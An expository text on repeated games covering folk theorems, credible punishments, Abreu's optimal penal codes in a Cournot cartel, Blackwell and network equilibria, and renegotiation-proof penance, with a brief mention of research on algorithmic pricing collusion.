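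Now let α be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium gives. The player with the good deviation can get 1/4 today and at least α from tomorrow, so

α ≥ (1 − δ) × 1/4 + δα,

and therefore α is at least 1/4. The players get exactly 1/4 if they all toss fair coins, which is an equilibrium of the stage game. If they could not randomise, two of them would always make the same choice, the third could get 1 by joining them, and no equilibrium would pay less than 1.

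Because all three players always get the same payoff, the others cannot hurt a deviator without hurting themselves equally. They also cannot threaten a reluctant punisher with anything worse than what the original deviator faces. The theorem of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein covers this game only for players who do not discount. Players who discount even slightly cannot sustain an average payoff between 0 and 1/4.

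### Rewards for punishers

In most games, players' interests differ enough for the group to reward those who punish. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for three or more players has three phases:

1. The players follow the agreed plan until one of them, say player j, deviates.
2. The others minmax player j for long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. The players switch permanently to a new plan. It pays player j somewhat less than the original one did, and it pays everyone else a small bonus compared with what they would get if they had been the target.

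If player k refuses to punish player j, the second phase starts again with player k as the target, and in the third phase the bonus goes to the other players. Player j has no reason to disrupt the punishment, since doing so brings at most the minmax payoff today and makes the punishment longer.

Patient players accept this arrangement because the loss from punishing is temporary, while the bonus lasts forever. Suppose that punishing leaves a player 2 worse off than refusing in each of the first five periods, and 0.1 better off in every period after that. At δ = 0.99, the loss has a present value of 9.8 and the bonus 9.5, so the player refuses. At δ = 0.995, the loss is 9.9 and the bonus 19.5, so the player punishes.

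To give such bonuses, the group must be able to treat players differently. Fudenberg and Maskin assume *full dimensionality*, meaning the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, each combination of payoffs is a point in space, and these points must fill a solid body. The group can then raise or lower one player's payoff slightly without changing anyone else's. The game with a common payoff fails this condition because all its points lie on a line.

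Full dimensionality is stricter than necessary. If three players always divide a fixed sum, their payoffs lie on a plane, so full dimensionality fails. Yet they can still punish one player by giving that player a smaller share and the others larger ones. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, replaced full dimensionality with the condition that no two players have *equivalent utilities*. Two players have equivalent utilities if rescaling and shifting one's payoffs can make them identical to the other's, so that both players rank outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same way.

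The weaker condition is enough because an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time. The group needs a separate long-run plan for each player, such that every player does worse under their own plan than under anybody else's. To build these plans, Abreu and colleagues start with a set of outcomes that no two players rank the same way. The plan for player i mixes all of these outcomes, with the largest weight on player i's least favorite, the next largest on the second worst, and so on. Since the other players' plans use the same weights in a different order, none of them is as bad for player i. The group can then mix these plans with the agreed payoffs to keep everybody above the minmax.

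Abreu and colleagues end the punishment by public lottery. It continues after each period with probability q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) periods on average. To deter very patient players, q must be high enough that a deviator's best possible one-period payoff is less than what the deviator would otherwise have received over that period and the expected punishment. If the best possible payoff is 10, the minmax is 0 and the player's own long-run plan gives 1 per period, the punishment must last more than 9 periods on average.

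The 1994 condition, that no two players have equivalent utilities, is also necessary for the folk theorem in the many games where the group cannot hold any two players to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. Where the group can do this to players with the same interests, their shared interests need not matter. Two-player games do not need the condition because the players can minmax each other simultaneously.

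When players do share interests and the group cannot minmax them together, the lowest equilibrium payoff is higher than the ordinary minmax. Benoît and Krishna use a measure introduced by Quan Wen, the *effective minmax*. Player i's effective minmax is the lowest payoff the group can hold i to when any one of the players who share i's interests, including i, can deviate to raise it. It is 1/4 in the common-payoff game. Wen proved that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their effective minmax.

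### Punishers who must be unpredictable

In many games, the other players can hold a deviator to the minmax payoff only by choosing their actions at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, an opponent can beat anyone who always makes the same choice. A punisher who is supposed to randomise may prefer one action to the others and might choose it every time. The other players see only the action taken, so they cannot tell whether the punisher randomised.

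Fudenberg and Maskin make the later reward depend on the actions the punisher took. Suppose action X gives a punisher a payoff 1 higher today than action Y. The group can cancel this advantage by making the punisher's average payoff from tomorrow on (1 − δ)/δ lower after X than after Y. The punisher is then indifferent between the two and willing to randomise as required. The difference must be about 0.11 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.01 at δ = 0.99, so patient players can make these adjustments while keeping most of the reward for punishing.

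Abreu and colleagues achieve the same effect with probabilities. When a punisher takes the less attractive action, play is more likely to move to a plan that gives the punisher a higher payoff without changing the punished player's. A punisher whose interests are directly opposed to the punished player's needs no such adjustment, because minmaxing that player is also the punisher's best choice in the current period.

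Both methods need the exact discount factor. If the group sets the difference at 0.11 for a punisher whose δ is really 0.99, the punisher will always choose Y, and the victim can exploit this. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines which threats remain credible when nobody knows exactly how patient the players are. In a *Blackwell equilibrium*, the same strategies are an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. It is named after David Blackwell, who introduced a similar standard for single-person decisions. Blackwell equilibrium suits cases where the length of a relationship is uncertain, or where a player is really a group, such as a country or a firm, whose members differ in patience.

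A player in a Blackwell equilibrium can randomise only among actions that pay the same today. To prove this, Cavounidis and colleagues write the difference in total payoff between two actions as

f(δ) = g₀ + g₁δ + g₂δ² + …,

where g₀ is the difference today, g₁ the difference tomorrow, and so on. A player who randomises must be indifferent, so f(δ) must be 0 at every discount factor in some range. A series of this kind can equal 0 throughout a range only if every one of its terms is 0. Today's difference, g₀, must therefore be 0 as well, and later rewards cannot make up for it.

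Requiring punishers to be indifferent between the actions they mix raises the lowest payoff to which they can hold a player. In one of the paper's examples, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing L and R with equal probability. But R always gives player 2 a higher payoff than L, so player 2 would not randomise between them in a Blackwell equilibrium. The harshest mixture that leaves player 2 indifferent combines L with a third action and holds player 1 to 3/4. Without randomising, player 2 could hold player 1 only to 1.

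Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem with this higher minimum in place of the ordinary minmax, assuming full dimensionality. Punishments that require no private randomisation are unaffected. For example, the three periods of mutual D in Fudenberg and Maskin's game are credible and deter cheating at every δ above about 0.87. Nash reversion also still works, because players who randomise in a stage-game equilibrium are already indifferent in the current period.

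Requiring a Blackwell equilibrium is more restrictive when players cannot see one another's actions clearly. If they see only a noisy public signal and have no public lottery, then in almost all games players in a Blackwell equilibrium randomise only when they play a stage-game equilibrium. If each player sees only a private signal, and these signals are independent given the actions, players always defect in any Blackwell equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

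### When only neighbours see the cheating

So far, every player has known who deviated. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players in a network who see only their neighbours' actions and can message only those neighbours. Before the group can punish a deviator, news of the deviation has to reach players who did not see it, possibly through players who would gain by lying.

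Benso proves that the folk theorem holds for such a network if it is *2-connected*, meaning that it stays connected after the removal of any one player. The set of payoffs must again have full dimension. A ring is 2-connected because news can travel around it in both directions. A star, in which everyone else is linked only to a central player, is not 2-connected, because the central player controls everything the others learn. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown that the theorem fails for some payoffs if the network is not 2-connected.

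Benso's equilibrium adds a communication phase between the deviation and the punishment. A reward phase follows the punishment, much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme. The reward could tempt a player to falsely accuse a neighbour, help punish them, and collect the bonus. To prevent this, each message includes a random number that serves as an authentication key, and players must send the same message to every neighbour in a chosen group. Those neighbours can then expose a lie by passing on the liar's name and the key. They can also recognise some false reports because they arrive sooner than news could have travelled from the accused player.

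If the longest cycle in the network has n players, the communication protocol runs for n − 3 blocks of 2n − 3 periods each. In a ring of ten players, that is 119 periods, during which the players otherwise carry on as before. At δ = 0.99, a loss 119 periods away counts for about 30 percent as much as the same loss today. At δ = 0.9, it counts for less than a thousandth of 1 percent, so a threat that would deter a cheater if it took effect at once would have almost no effect.

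## A cartel's one-period price war followed by forgiveness

By the folk theorems, players can sustain almost any arrangement if they are patient enough. At a given discount factor, the arrangements they can sustain depend on the harshest punishment they can credibly threaten. Dilip Abreu studied such punishments in the 1980s, and one of his main applications was a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep the price high. If a member cheats, all the firms fight a short, ruinous price war and then forgive one another.

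### Two firms that restrict output

Two firms make the same product at a cost of 0.1 per unit. In each period, they choose their outputs at the same time. The price is 1 minus their total output, or zero if the total is more than 1. This is a *Cournot* duopoly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, analyses the same model for any number of firms. The firms see each other's past outputs, so neither can cheat in secret.

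A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(0.9 − q − r), as long as the price is above zero. Its best reply is to produce (0.9 − r)/2, and its profit is then the square of that output. This gives the three profits that matter:

| | Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the monopoly output | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.10125 |
| Cheating on the cartel | 0.3375 | 0.225 | 0.4375 | 0.1139 |
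| Stage-game equilibrium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 |

The firms maximize their joint profit by producing 0.45 in total, so an equal split gives each a quota of 0.225. A firm that cheats produces 50% more than its quota. In the stage-game equilibrium, each firm produces 0.3, which is its best reply to the other's output.

Suppose the firms threaten to return to the stage-game equilibrium forever after any cheating. By Friedman's formula, this sustains the cartel if δ is at least

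(0.1139 − 0.10125)/(0.1139 − 0.09) = 9/17,

or about 0.53. At δ = 0.5 the threat is slightly too weak. A cheater averages 0.5 × 0.1139 + 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.1020, compared with 0.10125 for staying in the cartel.

### The price war

At δ = 0.5, the firms can use a *stick-and-carrot* punishment instead. In the period after any cheating, each firm produces 1.0125, which is four and a half times its quota. The price falls to zero, and each firm loses its production cost of 0.10125. The cartel resumes in the next period if both firms produced 1.0125. Otherwise, they repeat the price war.

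The firms are always either in the cartel or in a price war, so two checks are enough. During the price war, a firm that obeys loses 0.10125 today and earns 0.10125 in every later period. Its punishment payoff is

P = 0.5 × (−0.10125) + 0.5 × 0.10125 = 0.

A firm that disobeys cannot make a profit, because its rival alone produces more than customers will buy at any positive price. Every unit the firm makes costs 0.1 and sells for nothing, so its best option is to produce nothing. That makes d also 0, equal to P, so the firm has no reason to refuse.

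Refusing saves the firm 0.10125 today, but the price war restarts tomorrow, when the firm would otherwise have been back in the cartel. It then loses 0.10125 instead of earning 0.10125, a difference of 0.2025. At δ = 0.5, that difference is worth 0.10125 today, which cancels the saving. A firm that refused in every period would also average 0, since it would never produce again.

During the cartel, a firm that cheats gets at most 0.1139 today and faces P from tomorrow on. Its average payoff is at most 0.5 × 0.1139 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.057, well below the 0.10125 it gets by keeping to its quota. The cartel is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

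No punishment could be harsher, because a firm can always close down and get 0, its minmax payoff. A cheater returns to the cartel after one bad period, yet its average payoff from the start of the price war is the same as if it had left the industry for good. Under Nash reversion, it would average 0.09. The firm that did not cheat suffers the same loss as the cheater and takes part for the same reason. Both firms would gain by agreeing to skip the price war, but subgame perfection requires only that neither firm can gain by deviating alone.

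### How big a stick

The firms do not need such a drastic price war at δ = 0.5. Cheating is unprofitable whenever P is at most 0.0886, so a much smaller increase in output for one period is enough. The table shows what happens when each firm produces various amounts in the punishment period before the cartel resumes:

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit in that period | P | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
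| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.0956 | 0.09 | Too mild to deter cheating |
| 0.3375 | 0.325 | 0.0759 | 0.0886 | 0.0791 | Works |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.0256 | 0.04 | Firms refuse to take part |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.0106 | 0.0025 | Works |
| 1.0125 | 0 | −0.10125 | 0 | 0 | Works |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.0094 | 0 | Firms refuse to take part |

An output of 0.5 each fails even though the larger output of 0.8 works. If both firms produce 0.5, the price is zero, but a firm that cuts back to 0.2 raises the price to 0.3 and earns 0.04, which is more than P. If the rival produces 0.8, a firm gains almost nothing by cutting back. A larger output therefore makes the price war worse for both firms, but it also leaves each firm with less to gain by refusing to take part.

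Patient firms need a harsher one-period punishment to bring P down to 0, because they place more weight on the cartel profits that follow. At δ = 0.8, each firm would have to produce 4.05 in a single period, about four times what the whole market would demand at a price of zero. Firms without that much capacity can hold a longer price war instead. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, each of the two firms produces 1 per period and loses 0.1. At δ = 0.8, three such periods give a P of about 0.003, and a fourth would push it below 0. Nash reversion would also protect the cartel at this discount factor, so the firms would need the longer price war only if the temptation to cheat were larger.

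Cartels with more members are harder to sustain because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. With ten firms, Nash reversion sustains the monopoly output if δ is at least 0.75, and a one-period price war does so if δ is at least 0.67.

### One worst punishment for each player

The cartel's plan is an example of what Abreu (1988) calls a *simple strategy profile*. With n players, it consists of n + 1 paths, each of which specifies everyone's actions in every period. One is the path the players intend to follow, and the others are punishment paths, one for each player. Whenever a player deviates alone from the current path, the players start that player's punishment path from the beginning. If several players deviate at once, the others ignore it.

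The punishment paths form a *simple penal code*. If each path is the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium for the player it punishes, they form an *optimal penal code*. In the duopoly at δ = 0.5, the same path punishes either firm, with one period at 1.0125 followed by the cartel. This path is optimal because it holds each firm to its minmax payoff.

Abreu's main theorem covers equilibria in pure strategies, in which players do not randomise. Any path of play that a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce is also the outcome of a simple strategy profile that uses an optimal penal code. This is because the way the original equilibrium continues after a deviation by player i is itself an equilibrium, so it gives i at least as much as i's worst equilibrium does. Replacing that continuation with i's worst equilibrium makes deviating no more attractive and leaves the payoff from obeying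 unchanged, so player i still obeys.

The same replacement works within the punishment paths, since each of them is also an equilibrium path. No player can then gain by deviating once from any path, so the new profile is subgame perfect by the one-shot deviation principle. Checking whether players can sustain an arrangement therefore requires finding only the lowest payoff each player can get in equilibrium. If the threat of that payoff does not deter a player from breaking the arrangement, no other credible threat will.

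The proof assumes that a worst equilibrium exists. Otherwise, there might be a sequence of ever harsher punishments with no harshest one. Ray proves that it exists if the available actions form a closed and bounded set, payoffs change continuously with actions, and the stage game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. He uses an idea from Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who call a set of payoffs *self-generating* if players can achieve each payoff in it by choosing suitable actions today and receiving a payoff from the same set tomorrow, with deviations deterred by the threat of another payoff from the set. Every payoff in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

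At δ = 0.5, the duopoly has a self-generating set with just two members, 0 and 0.10125 for each firm. The firms achieve 0.10125 by keeping to their quotas today and 0 by flooding the market today, and in both cases they get 0.10125 from tomorrow on. A firm that deviates from either plan gets 0 from tomorrow on instead, so the firms need no further threats.

### Why the punishment need not fit the offence

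A firm sets off the same price war whether it exceeds its quota by 1 percent, exceeds it by 50 percent, or refuses to take part in a price war. A milder punishment might deter a small offence, but the firms would gain nothing by using it, because in equilibrium no firm commits the offence.

Legal systems have reasons to scale penalties to the offence, but those reasons are absent here. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and some people commit crimes whatever the penalty. If robbery and murder carried the same sentence, a robber would have less reason to spare a witness. In Abreu's setting, every player sees exactly what the others did, and the threat of punishment deters every offence.

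Ray warns that this result does not hold in games without discounting. Players who do not discount may have no worst equilibrium, because they can always make a finite punishment longer. The escalating threats of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein are an example. With discounting, players can restart the same punishment instead of lengthening it.

An optimal penal code can require different actions from the cheater and the punisher. Ray shows this with Abreu's example of two firms that need a δ of 5/8 under Nash reversion. Each firm chooses low, medium or high output:

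| | Firm 2: Low | Firm 2: Medium | Firm 2: High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: Low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: Medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1: High** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep their outputs low and earn 10 each. Four punishments can sustain this, each at a lower discount factor than the one before:

| Punishment | Lowest δ at which it works |
|---|---|
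| Both firms choose medium output forever | 5/8, or 0.625 |
| Both choose high output once, then return to low | 3/5, or 0.6 |
| The cheater chooses medium and the other high once; then the cheater chooses low and the other medium forever | 4/7, or about 0.571 |
| The cheater chooses low and the other high forever | 8/15, or about 0.533 |

The stick-and-carrot punishment, in which both firms choose high output for one period, gives each firm a payoff of P = −15(1 − δ) + 10δ. A firm that refuses to take part gets 0 by choosing low output, so P must be at least 0, which requires δ ≥ 3/5.

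The punishment that works at the lowest δ never ends. The cheater gets 0 in every period and cannot do better against a rival with high output. The punisher earns 7 each period. It could earn 15 once by switching to medium output, but the firms would then swap roles and it would get 0 from then on. The punisher therefore carries on if 7 is at least 15(1 − δ), that is, if δ is at least 8/15. The cheater needs no reward for accepting this punishment, because it is already making its best reply.

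### Why the worst symmetric punishment has two phases

Player-specific punishments can be hard to find, so much of the theory concerns symmetric ones, in which all firms produce the same amount in every period, even when only one has cheated. No symmetric punishment is more severe than a single harsh period followed by the best symmetric equilibrium. Ray's proof applies to games like the quantity duopoly, where firms can make their losses as large as they like by raising output and a deviator's best profit does not rise when the others produce more.

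We can change any credible symmetric punishment in two steps. First, we replace everything after the opening period with the best symmetric equilibrium, which raises future payoffs. Then we raise output in the opening period until the extra loss cancels this gain, leaving P unchanged. The best deviation payoff d falls or stays the same because the other firms are producing more. Since P was at least d before the change, it still is, so the new punishment is just as severe and still credible.

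The worst such punishment also has P = d. Otherwise, the firms could raise output slightly more in the harsh period, which would lower P without raising d.

*A note on Abreu (1986)* (Yasuda, 2005) quotes Abreu's summary of these results. The carrot is the most profitable symmetric output the firms can sustain by threatening this punishment. The stick and the carrot therefore depend on each other, and two simultaneous equations determine both. In the duopoly, the equations have a simple solution when δ is below 9/32, or about 0.28. Each firm produces 0.3 − 4δ/15 in the cartel and 0.3 + 4δ/15 in the punishment period, which are equally far from the stage-game equilibrium output of 0.3. At δ = 0.2, each firm produces 0.247 in the cartel and 0.353 for one period after any cheating.

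Once δ reaches 9/32, the firms can sustain the full monopoly output, which Nash reversion supports only from 9/17. Firms too impatient for this can still restrict output somewhat under either threat. The table shows the highest profit per firm:

| δ | Nash reversion | Stick-and-carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0937 | 0.0966 |
| 0.2 | 0.0967 | 0.1003 |
| 0.3 | 0.0990 | 0.10125 (full cartel) |
| 0.5 | 0.1012 | 0.10125 (full cartel) |

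At δ = 0.5, Nash reversion cannot sustain the full cartel, but it comes very close, since the firms only have to raise their quotas from 0.225 to about 0.229. The harsher punishment matters more when firms are less patient. At δ = 0.2, it raises the gain over the stage-game equilibrium from 0.0067 to 0.0103.

The cost of production limits the punishments that impatient firms can credibly threaten. If production were free, firms could flood the market without losing money and would need little incentive to do it. A one-period price war would then sustain the duopoly's monopoly output at any δ of 1/8 or more, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's formula for this case. If the unit cost is 0.1, no symmetric punishment can sustain that output when δ is between 1/8 and 9/32.

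Some pricing algorithms have learned a form of temporary retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of programs to set prices by trial and error, then forced one program in each pair to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price too, and both usually returned to high prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, although the programs very rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) treat such retaliation as a simple penal code. They removed most of the collusion by penalising programs that responded differently to cooperation and defection, and by adding artificial experiences of unpunished price cuts. They acknowledge that the link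 to penal codes is a modelling assumption, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) give strong reasons to doubt it in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. In their 1,024 pairs of programs, a forced price increase usually led to the same response as a cut, and the best possible deviation against a trained rival raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. Programs of this kind would therefore fail the test of a credible punishment. More advanced algorithms may do better. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations.

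### Unequal firms and unequal punishments

A symmetric price war suits firms that have the same costs. Suppose the second firm's unit cost is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and both firms keep their quotas of 0.225. The second firm then earns 0.07875 per period in the cartel. To leave the first firm no profit from refusing to take part in the price war, the second must produce at least 0.9, which loses it 0.18 when the price is zero. It will accept this one-period loss only if δ is at least 0.70. The first firm, with its lower costs and higher cartel profit, would produce the same amount if δ is at least 0.47. The less efficient firm therefore limits how harsh a price war the cartel can threaten, unless the firms give it a larger quota or use a different kind of punishment.

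Even identical firms may do better with unequal punishments. As Yasuda notes, a symmetric punishment that leaves firms with more than their minmax payoff is not the harshest one available. In the duopoly with δ = 9/32, the worst symmetric punishment still gives each firm an average payoff of about 0.069, so some asymmetric punishment would be harsher. Abreu could not describe the best asymmetric punishments as completely as the symmetric ones. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) also shows that when firms do not share profits equally, the most profitable plans they can sustain may change a great deal over time, and the firm that earns more in one period can earn less in another.

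### When players can respond within the same period

Abreu's theorem assumes that players move simultaneously, so nobody can respond to a deviation until the next period. In many situations, however, players move in turn, as when a buyer hears an offer before accepting or rejecting it, or an established firm sees a competitor enter before deciding whether to fight. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that a simple penal code may not be enough in such games.

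In one of their examples, a potential entrant can stay out of a market or enter with one of two products. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 11. If it enters with product M, the incumbent can acquiesce, which gives each firm 6, or fight, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 5. If it enters with product R, the incumbent cannot fight, and each firm earns 3. In the second and final period, the firms play a coordination game with three equilibria, in which both earn 6, both earn 4 or both earn 2. Each firm's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two periods.

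The incumbent would like to keep the entrant out by promising the best equilibrium, worth 6, in the second period. If the incumbent acquiesces to product M, the entrant gets at least 6 + 2 = 8, so the threat of a bad second period is not enough and the incumbent has to fight. Fighting lowers the incumbent's first-period payoff by 1, so it needs a reward in the second. The firms can provide one by playing the equilibrium worth 4 if the incumbent fought and the one worth 2 if it acquiesced. The incumbent then gets 5 + 4 = 9 by fighting and 6 + 2 = 8 by acquiescing, so it fights, and the entrant gets only 1 + 4 = 5.

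After product R, however, the second period must pay 2. If it paid 4, the entrant would get 3 + 4 = 7 and would choose R over staying out. But if the second period paid 2 after any entry, the incumbent would have no reason to fight. The two kinds of entry therefore require different second periods.

If the firms moved simultaneously, the problem would not arise. The incumbent would commit to fighting product M before knowing whether the entrant had chosen it, and would lose nothing by doing so because the entrant stays out. A second period worth 2 after any entry would then be enough. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004) explain in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* that the problem arises when someone must act against their immediate interest to punish the deviator within the same period. That person needs a later reward, and the right reward can depend on what the deviator did.

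The reward is hard to set in this example because the two firms have the same interests in the second period, so anything that rewards the incumbent also rewards the entrant. A different problem arises when several punishers compete for the reward. In another of the paper's games, one player can either cooperate, which creates a benefit of 20 for two others to share, or offer them bribes that total 10. The first player profits if either accepts a bribe, so both must refuse.

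Under a simple penal code, the division of future benefits cannot depend on the bribes, and the best it can do is give each of the two players 10 per period after they refuse. Either player might be offered the whole bribe of 10, so cooperation requires 10(1 − δ) ≤ 10δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. If the division can depend on the bribes, the player who turned down more can get a larger share of the 20. The future benefits then only have to outweigh the sum of the two bribes, and a δ of 1/3 is enough.

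The same problem arises when a monopolist pays customers not to buy from a more efficient newcomer. The paper's model has two customers, and if either signs an exclusive contract, the newcomer stays out. Suppose the monopolist can earn 1 from each customer, and each customer would gain 1.5 from the newcomer's entry. Under a simple penal code, the customers can keep the market open if δ is at least 1/4. If the customer who refused the larger payment gets the larger reward, 1/5 is enough.

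Punishments that depend on the offence can also be harsher for a small offence than for a large one. Suppose two partners each invest 1 in a joint project that brings in 3. The first partner then offers the second a share of the revenue, and if the second rejects it, both lose that period's investment. At δ = 0.6, a simple penal code can guarantee the second partner an offer of at most 1.2, while a more flexible plan can guarantee 1.5.

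Under the flexible plan, if the offer is at least 0.75 but below 1.5, the second partner accepts it, and the two never invest again. If it is below 0.75, the second partner rejects it, and they resume their partnership at 1.5 in the next period. The second partner gives up little by rejecting a very low offer, and the rejection leaves the first with a loss, so the partners don't also need to end the relationship. The second partner would not give up an offer of 1.4 for the sake of future cooperation, so only the end of the partnership can deter the first from making it.

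Such exceptions matter mainly when players have limited patience. For very patient players, small differences in later payoffs outweigh anything they can gain within a period, and the order of moves matters little. In the partnership, a simple penal code does as well as any other plan once δ reaches 2/3.

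## Penance: punishments the victim has no reason to cancel

The price war can be subgame perfect even though both firms in the two-member cartel would gain by agreeing to skip it. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who can talk to each other are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them both. A firm that expects its rival to agree to skip the punishment can cheat, collect 0.1139 for one period, and lose nothing afterwards.

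Grim trigger has the same weakness. It can sustain cooperation only if players believe cooperation will last, and players who believe this "will not abjure it just because one of them once cheated" (Farrell and Maskin).

The ability to renegotiate can leave everybody worse off. In Ray's two-period game with three actions, the players could earn 5 each in the first period because cheating would lead to a second-period equilibrium worth 1 instead of one worth 4. If they can talk before the second period, they will agree on the equilibrium worth 4 whatever has happened. Cheating then goes unpunished, so they cannot sustain the 5, and the best they can do is earn 4 in both periods.

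### Comparing an equilibrium with itself

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations gives both players more than another does. A continuation is what the strategies prescribe after a particular history. The idea is that players who accept a continuation as workable after one history could agree to switch to it after another.

In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger has two continuations: permanent cooperation, which pays each player 2, and permanent defection, which pays each player 1. Both players prefer cooperation, so grim trigger fails the test. The cartel's price war fails for the same reason, as does Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme in which two players minmax each other.

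Passing the test means only that the players would not want to replace a threat with another continuation of the same plan. It does not show that the equilibrium is good for them. For example, a plan to defect in every period, whatever happens, passes because it has only one continuation.

### One period of penance

Players in the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation with a punishment that the victim has no reason to cancel. A player who defects does penance by cooperating for one period while the victim defects. Then both go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again, and if the victim departs from the plan, the victim must do penance instead.

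The offender gets 0 during the penance and 2 in every later period, so

P = (1 − δ) × 0 + δ × 2 = 2δ.

The best deviation payoff d is 1, since an offender who defects against a defector gets 1. The offender therefore accepts the penance if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. The threat also deters the original offence if

2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 2δ,

which holds for the same values of δ. Grim trigger needs a δ of 1/2 as well, and no strategy can sustain cooperation below that.

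The victim's position is quite different under the two plans. The table shows the average payoffs at δ = 0.8 after player 1 has defected:

| What happens next | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both forget the defection | 2 | 2 |
| Both defect forever | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect for two periods, then cooperate | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Player 1 does penance for one period, then both cooperate | 1.6 | 2.2 |

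Player 1 would like to be forgiven, but player 2 would lose 0.2 by agreeing. Player 2 needs no threat to carry out the punishment, because defecting against a cooperator gives player 2 a payoff of 3 today. No other plan would make both players better off. The punishment payoffs (1.6, 2.2) are a weighted average of (0, 3) and (2, 2), and in this game any plan that gives player 1 at least 1.6 gives player 2 at most 2.2.

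Penance begins like tit for tat, but the offender treats the victim's defection as part of the plan and does not retaliate, so the two players do not keep retaliating in turn.

Van Damme (1986, published 1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain every payoff the folk theorem allows in this game, even when they can renegotiate, by using punishments from which the punisher always profits. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit van Damme with correcting the claim in early notes that cooperation in the dilemma would not survive renegotiation.

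Whether penance has the same threshold as grim trigger depends on the payoffs. If a lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0, one period of penance would give P = 3δ − 1, and the offender would accept it only if δ were at least 2/3, while grim trigger would still work for any δ of at least 1/2.

### What the punishment must do for each player

Farrell and Maskin extend this idea to other two-player games. Suppose an agreement gives the players average payoffs v₁ and v₂, both above the minmax. Patient players can sustain it in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if there is a punishment profile for each player that meets two conditions:

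- The punished player's best deviation payoff is below that player's payoff from the agreement.
- The other player gets at least as much as from the agreement.

Because of the first condition, the players can choose a number of punishment periods that makes P low enough to deter cheating but still higher than d. Because of the second, the victim has no reason to end the punishment early. In the dilemma, when player 1 is the offender, both conditions are met if player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects. Player 1 can get at most 1 when player 2 defects, which is below 2, and player 2 gets 3 when player 1 cooperates.

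In the ordinary folk theorem, the same minmax punishment can support every agreement. If players can renegotiate, the punishment needed may depend on the agreement, because a victim who does well under the agreement must also do well while punishing.

The conditions are also necessary, except when the first holds with equality. Among the continuations that are worst for player 1, take the one player 2 likes best. Player 2 must get at least v₂ from it, since otherwise both players would want to return to the agreement. Player 2 must also get at least v₂ in its first period. If player 2 got less than that in the first period, player 2 would do better from the second period on than from the continuation as a whole. Player 1 could not do better as well, because both would then skip the first period. The continuation starting in the second period would therefore be just as bad for player 1 and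 better for player 2, which contradicts the choice of the original one.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's original proof that the conditions are sufficient, and gave a correct proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The mistake affects agreements that require the players to vary their actions to reach the right average. Farrell and Maskin assumed that the players could produce a certain average by randomising independently, but in some games they can do so only by coordinating their choices. Günther pointed out in an earlier draft, *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017), that this step would be trivial if players could coordinate, for example by a public lottery. Agreements in which the players do the same thing every period, such as mutual cooperation, don't need the step.

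### Penance in a cartel

The two-firm cartel can replace its price war with penance. Suppose a firm that has cheated produces nothing for one period, while the other produces the whole monopoly output of 0.45 and earns 0.2025. Both then return to their quotas. At δ = 0.5, the cheater's punishment payoff is

P = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10125 ≈ 0.0506.

If the cheater refuses to stay out of the market, the most it can earn is also 0.0506, by producing 0.225, so it has no reason to refuse. A firm that cheats averages about 0.082, compared with 0.10125 in the cartel, so the threat deters cheating. The firms' joint profit is 0.2025 in every period, including the penance, and they cannot both gain by changing the plan.

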